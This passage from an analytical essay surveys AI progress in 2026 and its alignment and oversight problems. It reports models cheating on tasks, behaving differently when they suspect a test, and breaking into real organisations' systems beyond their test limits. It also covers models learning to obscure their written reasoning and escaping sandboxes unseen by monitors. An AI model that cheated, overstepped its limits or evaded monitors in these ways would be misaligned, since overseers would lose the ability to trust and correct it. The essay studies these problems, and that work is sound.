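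Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress so far. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects) and the general public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most but predicted a score of only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

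Forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration either, according to thezvi. He puts the doubling several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought far too fast.

Todd scored predictions about revenue and benchmarks, which had been rising for years. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 concern something that has never happened, so Todd's results are weak grounds for moving every forecast earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI against which to check anyone's accuracy. Experts' answers are also unstable. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys only a year apart, and the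 wording of the question alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Even people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree sharply. The record of past predictions is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI research will not speed up, but it helps much less in choosing between 2027 and 2032.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible dates and to decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. One trigger they suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic would be about halfway to that threshold if leading a piece of work counts as automating it.

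## What a jump in capability changes: benefits and dangers

In 2026 AI systems improved abruptly at mathematical proof and computer security. Neither field is typical of work, because machines can check success in both. But the two fields give the best evidence so far of what happens when a new ability arrives before anyone is ready for it.

### Mathematics, February to November

In February, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Later in the spring, one of its general-purpose models settled an 80-year-old geometry problem, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. By August, an early version of Astra had produced new results on ten well-known problems for about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics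 and theoretical computer science*. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family covers about one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

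About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error in one of the withdrawn manuscripts had invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, without which outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem it still can't solve.

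One of the October manuscripts shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which lowers that limit to 1/2. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

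### A simulated network that was meant to last

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6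 Astra.

AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, contained a planted route for attackers, unlike Zero Energy. According to AISI, no model had completed even the easier network before April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions in December favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

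Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a similar jump. In tests against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, so the best-protected systems still withstood both.

Attacks on real organisations also appear to be increasing. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and one major attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

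### Proving that software cannot crash

Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones tried, but such proofs used to take a great deal of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026), verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

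Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into statements to be proved. Claude then wrote proofs covering 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs built from these libraries will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover all these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

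This works without anyone having to trust Claude, because a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense along the way. However, the proofs apply to a simplified model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, and only to the parts of each library that the tests reach. A library that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as by accepting an update it should have refused.

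Anthropic tested how well its models find flaws of that second kind, known as logic bugs. Given only the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The newer models had probably read about many of the older bugs in training. On the nine bugs that no model could recall, the scores were zero, one and five, so the improvement is real but smaller than it first looks. In a related test, Claude Mythos 5 found eight bugs when it had to work out what the code was supposed to do, and all 21 when researchers told it. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in specifying what a program should do, which people also have to get right in a formal proof.

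### Which side gains first?

People must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that AISI regards the new attack skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer could hardly remove these skills without also making the model worse at ordinary software work.

A simple calculation shows why repair matters so much. Suppose a system has n flaws, attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, and defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find before anyone exploits them. The number left for attackers to use is

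n × p × (1 − r × p)

For a system with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Chance of finding each flaw | All found flaws repaired | Half repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better AI helps attackers at first but eventually leaves them with almost nothing to exploit. If defenders repair only half, each improvement in AI makes the system less safe. The formula assumes that both sides search independently and equally well, and that nobody adds new flaws, so the general pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

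In the spring of 2026, software flaws were being found much faster than they were being fixed. Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms had checked 1,900 of them and found that about 91% were real. The volunteers and companies that maintain the software had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes were in place by 22 May. Many more fixes have presumably followed, but the shortage of people to check the findings is a harder problem than any single bug. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

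Whoever gets access to a model first can start searching for vulnerabilities first. Goryachev reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before the public. The public version refuses advanced offensive work, and OpenAI is gradually loosening the limits for vetted defenders. This gives defenders a head start, but only until somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

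AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that it doesn't know whether open models will match the most recent jumps as quickly. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports a looser official expectation that they will catch up some time in 2027.

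Machine-checked proofs could eventually make the race to repair flaws less important, because software proved free of a certain kind of flaw has no such flaws to find. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes this argument, though Galois has a commercial interest in formal verification. Proofs don't fix default passwords or equipment too old to update, which ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* includes among familiar weaknesses. Well-maintained software may well become safer than ever, but hospitals, councils and small firms that take months to install an update are likely to be worse off at first.

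### Misuse in biology

An AI that helps a researcher understand a disease could also help someone who wants to cause one. The person's intentions are the problem here, so an AI that faithfully does what its user wants makes the danger greater. (Agents that act against their users' intentions are a separate danger.)

Defence is slower in biology than in computing. A software company can send out a repair within hours, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed in record time, were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Attackers are slower too, because biological work requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and experiments can go no faster than cells grow, however fast the AI is. Governments can therefore intervene outside the AI itself, for instance by having DNA manufacturers screen their orders.

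It is much less clear how much current models help a would-be attacker here than in computing, where AISI could build a network and watch what happened. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore has to rely on indirect tests, and it cannot withdraw the model if those tests prove wrong.

### Power for whoever controls the compute

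Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. AI that did their work would remove that check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use such systems to seize power, especially if the AI were loyal to particular leaders or if only a few people had access to the most capable models. The group could do this even with an AI that obeyed its operators perfectly.

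This concentration is more likely because compute is expensive and a few companies own so much of it. A company that keeps its best model to itself can also run as many copies as its chips allow, while competitors and governments may not know what the model can do. Mathematicians have experienced a mild version of this, since they can read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts but cannot use the model that produced them. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

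Several companies have models of similar strength, which limits the power of any one company. Open-weight models limit it further, since no provider can change them or cut off their users. But they are also the hardest to keep from criminals, so a policy that reduces the danger of concentrated power tends to increase the danger of criminal use, and vice versa. The better compromise is probably wide but supervised access to capable models, with outside inspectors able to see what companies run internally.

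### More results than people can absorb

At one week per manuscript, checking all of OpenAI's manuscripts would take one expert about 15 years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof.

Lean can remove much of this burden. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code, far too long for anyone to read, yet the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it the day after he announced it. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a job that Anthropic had expected to take years.

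A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, decide whether the result matters, and explain it so that others can learn from it. In an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao is hopeful and imagines large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

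The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, chose a cruder solution when AI made some kinds of paper very easy to write. In October 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Courts, drug regulators and benefit offices would face a much bigger problem than arXiv's if AI multiplied their workload, because few of them have anything like the proof checker Lean to tell a sound submission from a bad one.

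### Delay and haste

The best argument against delaying advanced AI is the harm to people it would have helped. About 60 million people die every year, mostly from disease and old age. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths, as well as a great deal of pain and poverty. Scientists are already using AI on a large scale. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics in January. Delay would also leave defenders without better tools while less careful developers, or hostile governments, kept working.

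The case against haste rests on irreversible harms. Six million lives are less than 0.1% of the world's eight billion people. On a simple count of lives, losing that many to a year's delay would therefore be justified if the delay reduced the risk of human extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, and counting future generations makes the case stronger. The events of 2026 also make it hard to rely on an early warning. AISI built its hardest test with expert help and expected it to last, but the success rate went from zero to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next. Developers can predict loss much better than the abilities that come with it. Yudkowsky compares the Riemann proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Neither is a weapon yet, but the process that produced the proof may soon produce something much more dangerous, including AI that is very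 good at improving AI.

Both calculations leave out something important. New medicines have to go through trials, so delaying AI by a year may delay treatments by less than a year. And a delay reduces risk only if people use the time to repair software, test models or work out how to control them, and if competitors don't catch up.

The two sides also often have different delays in mind. Holding back a model's public release for six months while defenders use it sacrifices fairly little, since the useful work can start at once under supervision. Halting development would mean losing everything the next model might help discover, so justifying it requires a much larger reduction in risk and some assurance that other developers would stop too.

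## What happens to alignment and oversight as capability grows

The case for delay depends partly on how dangerous the next generation of AI would be. If more capable systems also behaved better, some of the danger would go away even if no one delayed development. A few recent test results suggest that they do behave better, but there are old arguments against expecting this, and overseers are losing some of their ability to check it.

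### Why intelligence need not bring good aims

It is natural to hope that a mind much wiser than ours would see what is right and do it. Bostrom argued against relying on this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The argument has two premises:

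1. Intelligence is skill at forming accurate beliefs and finding effective means to an end.
2. Accurate beliefs and effective means do not settle which ends to pursue.

If both are true, a system could be extremely intelligent and aim at almost anything. A chess program illustrates this on a small scale. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score it gives each position, the program will search just as well as before, but for the surest way to lose.

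Some moral philosophers reject the second premise because they think anyone who fully understood that an act was wrong would have a motive not to do it, so a superintelligence that understood morality would also be moral. Bostrom replies that a system without that motive might not count as fully rational in their sense, but it could still be extremely good at predicting and planning, the skills that would make it dangerous.

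In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue against the first premise. People who fear superintelligence imagine a general intelligence that can think about anything, which would include whether its goals are worth having. The usual answer is that it would judge its goals by the standards it already had, and so would approve of them. This answer works well for a machine with one clear goal but less well for one with many conflicting motives, which is probably closer to what training on human text produces. People also have conflicting motives, and they sometimes change their minds about what matters.

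Even if the thesis is true, it is only about what is possible. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they train their models at length to be helpful and honest. So the thesis doesn't show that AI will have bad goals, but it does mean that developers can't rely on extra compute to give AI good ones.

### Why different goals can lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things along the way. Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. It also has two premises:

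1. A capable agent tends to choose actions that make its goal more likely to be achieved.
2. For most goals, success is more likely if the agent keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains more resources.

A capable agent would have some reason to resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Suppose that switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it reach any of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, there is a 90% chance that it must stay on to get the one it ranks first. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

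Those theorems are about perfect planners with randomly chosen goals, and training produces neither. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow accepted random goals for the sake of argument and still found support for only some of Bostrom's claims. He found that rational agents would lean towards keeping their desires and making choices that leave more options open, but not, in general, towards acquiring resources or improving themselves. He concluded that the argument at best weakly supports predictions of catastrophe.

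An agent with a short, limited task gains little from seizing resources, and one that people can catch and punish may do better by cooperating. But the risk of punishment depends on how strong the agent is compared with its overseers. An agent with bad aims might behave well for as long as it is weak, which makes the good conduct of today's models less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

### What the tests find

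Anthropic grades its models' conduct with an automated audit and combines the results into a misalignment score, where lower is better. According to Kaplan's figures in IT之家, the scores fall by 16% as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Someone who thought that capability by itself made models worse would predict the opposite. But all four models come from one company and were trained to behave well by much the same methods, so the scores can't show what happens without that training.

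The security firm Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat, for instance by seeking a good grade without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports the results from 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two of the strongest models were among those that cheated least, but the gaps between companies are so large that training probably matters more than capability.

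Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if the training tasks allow it. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*. An internal review then found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including tasks that left ways to cheat. A more capable model will find more of these, so a developer has to improve its training tasks to keep cheating from increasing.

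A new model can also look safer than an older one on one test and less safe on another. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in an AISI exercise with no real systems, Astra went beyond its assignment and completed an attack on an outside party in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Some of that increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model can attempt the same attack and fail. The rate fell substantially when the instructions ruled out everything not listed.

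### Wrong goals or plain muddle?

The theoretical arguments concern agents that pursue stable goals, so it matters whether AI systems have any. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for them in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many times over, and fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model prefers A to B is then

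P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. If a model's choices are a muddle, no set of utilities fits them. Larger models' choices fitted much better. They also had far fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Some of the preferences were unpleasant, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others, and larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed.

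These were answers to forced choices, though, and a model can answer consistently without acting on its answers. A larger model has also learned more about the world, which would make its choices more consistent even if it were only describing what a typical person would like.

Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied failures instead, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran models on the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

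error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias and variance. Bias stays the same from one attempt to the next, as it would if the model were pursuing the wrong goal, while variance changes. They call variance's share of the error incoherence. Incoherence rose the longer the models reasoned. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent, or even less so. The researchers therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

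However, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model has improved. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. The larger model is better on both counts, but its incoherence is 60%, compared with 33% for the small one. Rising incoherence also doesn't contradict Mazeika's result, because a model could have consistent preferences about outcomes and still be erratic over a long task. It does weaken the inference from consistent preferences to competent scheming, though an erratic agent can still do a lot of damage.

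### When models know it is a test

Kaplan himself cautions that while Anthropic's scores are falling, the models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI checked six of its models in November. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports.

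A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. As an extreme case, take the top of each of OpenAI's ranges and imagine that a model behaves perfectly whenever it writes that it suspects a test. Misconduct could then show up in only 16% of test runs but in 76% of real sessions, so the test would understate the problem almost fivefold. (Written suspicions are also only the ones that testers can see.)

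Test awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests than in real use. A model that thinks a scenario is fake may conclude that nobody would get hurt and do things it would otherwise avoid. OpenAI found that models which reasoned more about how they were being graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). Test awareness therefore makes Anthropic's scores less informative, and it is unclear whether they are too low or too high. The problem will probably grow. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Pachocki expects awareness to keep increasing as pretraining improves.

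### The Claude break-ins

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. In September it published an alignment assessment of four such incidents, after a search of about 481 million records of earlier runs found no others as serious. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

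In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security firms that inspect new packages. Mythos 5 then used one firm's credentials to enter that firm's live database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model decided that the internet it had reached was a replica, broke into several unrelated systems, and stopped when it found a real company's name.

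In July Anthropic blamed mostly the faulty set-up, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its steps.

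The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote in 88% of replays that its target might be real, up from 11%, but it still went outside its limits in about 45% of them, roughly as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package there. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

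Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on) and recklessness. Mythos 5 looked for accounts, credentials and even money only because these would help it finish an exercise, which fits the theory of instrumental convergence. But the models pursued no goal beyond the exercise, didn't hide what they had done and didn't work with other agents. When researchers offered the research model a way to give up without penalty, it gave up every time within a few turns of losing its original target. The misjudgement was also more than confusion, since in 75% of replays that model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated.

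None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had warned of misconduct this serious. The company later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after writing that the scenario was simulated, and this time they were right, so it is unclear how often they would act that way in a real situation. Still, their lower rate and Anthropic's finding that adding more alignment exercises to training reduces biased reasoning suggest that developers can repair such faults once they know about them. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product and relied heavily on AI graders. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

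### A weaker judge and a stronger system

Anthropic's researchers could work out afterwards what Mythos 5 had done wrong because breaking into a company is plainly wrong. Overseers face a harder problem when they can't tell good work from bad. If a system designs a chip or plans a research programme that nobody on the staff fully understands, a grader will reward whatever looks good, and training will produce more of it. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system.

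Debate is one proposed way for people to oversee a model that knows more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a stronger model read a story and argue for different answers to questions about it. Human judges who had not read the story chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. However, the judges could check quotations from the story, and few real disputes allow that kind of check.

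A strong model may also outperform a weaker supervisor that trains it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about GPT-2's level, including its mistakes. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It avoided some of its supervisor's errors but fell short of its own full ability.

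Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured how oversight suffers as the gap widens, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player is expected to win ten times for every loss. Models of different strengths played four games in which one side tried to deceive and the other to catch it. For each model, the researchers compared its skill at the game with its general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots. They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated these chances of success:

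| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game about an escaping AI | 9.4% |

Larger gaps gave lower figures. A simplified calculation shows why adding steps to the chain does not solve the problem. It assumes that an overseer catches an equally strong system 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and that each 400-point lead the system has over the overseer divides those odds by ten. Checking a system 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 47% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 74% of the time each, or 55% together. The total falls to 49% with four steps and 27% with ten, because each added step is another chance to fail.

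These results come from games in which the deceivers were instructed to deceive. Real overseers can examine a system many times, search its past records and test it in ways no player could. A system that isn't trying to deceive anyone also needs far less watching. But a method that fails nine times in ten when the overseer is weaker is a poor way to oversee systems that may be much stronger than their overseers.

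### Why written reasoning helped, and why it helps less now

Over the past two years, overseers have had a large advantage that Engels' games leave out, because reasoning models write down much of their thinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, explains why this text can be informative. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so if a problem needs more steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard tasks, some of the reasoning therefore has to go through text that people can read. The paper calls this a unique opportunity and warns that it might be fragile.

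Early evidence on overseeing models by reading their reasoning was encouraging, but a later result was less so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes how reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and answers. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and several universities tested whether 13 models could alter their reasoning text when told to. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, which suggested that they could not hide their thinking even if they tried. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded 60.9% of the time on reasoning of moderate length, according to Financial Express.

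Models also need less written reasoning to solve problems. AISI measures this with mathematics problems that a model must answer without written working. The hardest that earlier models could solve would take a good competition student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the same student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

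In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced what makes a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A lower pretraining loss and some changes in network design improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Developers can't easily give up a lower pretraining loss, because it also makes pretrained models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover adds that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that sends signals through the same layers several times, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything.

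Training can more directly make a model's reasoning less revealing if it puts pressure on the reasoning text itself. Google studied this in a small experimental run. The share of the model's cheating that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, according to the safety card that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same.

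A model's ability to leave something out is not evidence that it intends to deceive. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. AISI's tests also relied on explicit instructions, which recent models still struggled to follow over tens of thousands of words. Long tasks may therefore stay easier to oversee than short ones for some time.

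Monitors can miss more violations when they also read a model's reasoning. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra, it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. OpenAI did not say how many records this covered or why the miss rate rose. Anthropic found a similar effect after the break-ins. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

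Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training largely restored readable reasoning in models whose reasoning had become less informative, and improved it in ordinary models. Developers can also choose a smaller model that writes long chains of reasoning over a larger one that writes short ones. The smaller model sometimes does equally well and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run, which gives a company with millions of users a strong reason not to choose it.

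### Can stronger monitors keep up?

Kaplan accepts that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to IT之家, he still thinks that if developers strengthen monitoring models in step with the models they watch, the monitors can track specific misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox (a closed test environment) or tampering with an evaluation.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour that led to the break-ins, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. AISI's results are mixed. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, tested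 with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

A monitor as strong as the system it watches would close the gap that Engels and colleagues measured. But developers would then have to trust the monitor, which may share the system's blind spots if both come from the same model family. AISI raised this concern after OpenAI temporarily required it to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning.

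Kaplan's approach suits misconduct that leaves a definite trace. But a monitor has no particular act to look for when an AI does safety research slightly less well than it could, or gives a manager subtly one-sided advice. To notice the problem, someone has to know what better work would have looked like.

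## Laws and controls that act on computing power

A frontier training run is hard to hide because it takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. Partly for that reason, several governments have tied their AI laws to the amount of compute used to train a model, although they are worried about what the model can do.

### Why regulators chose compute

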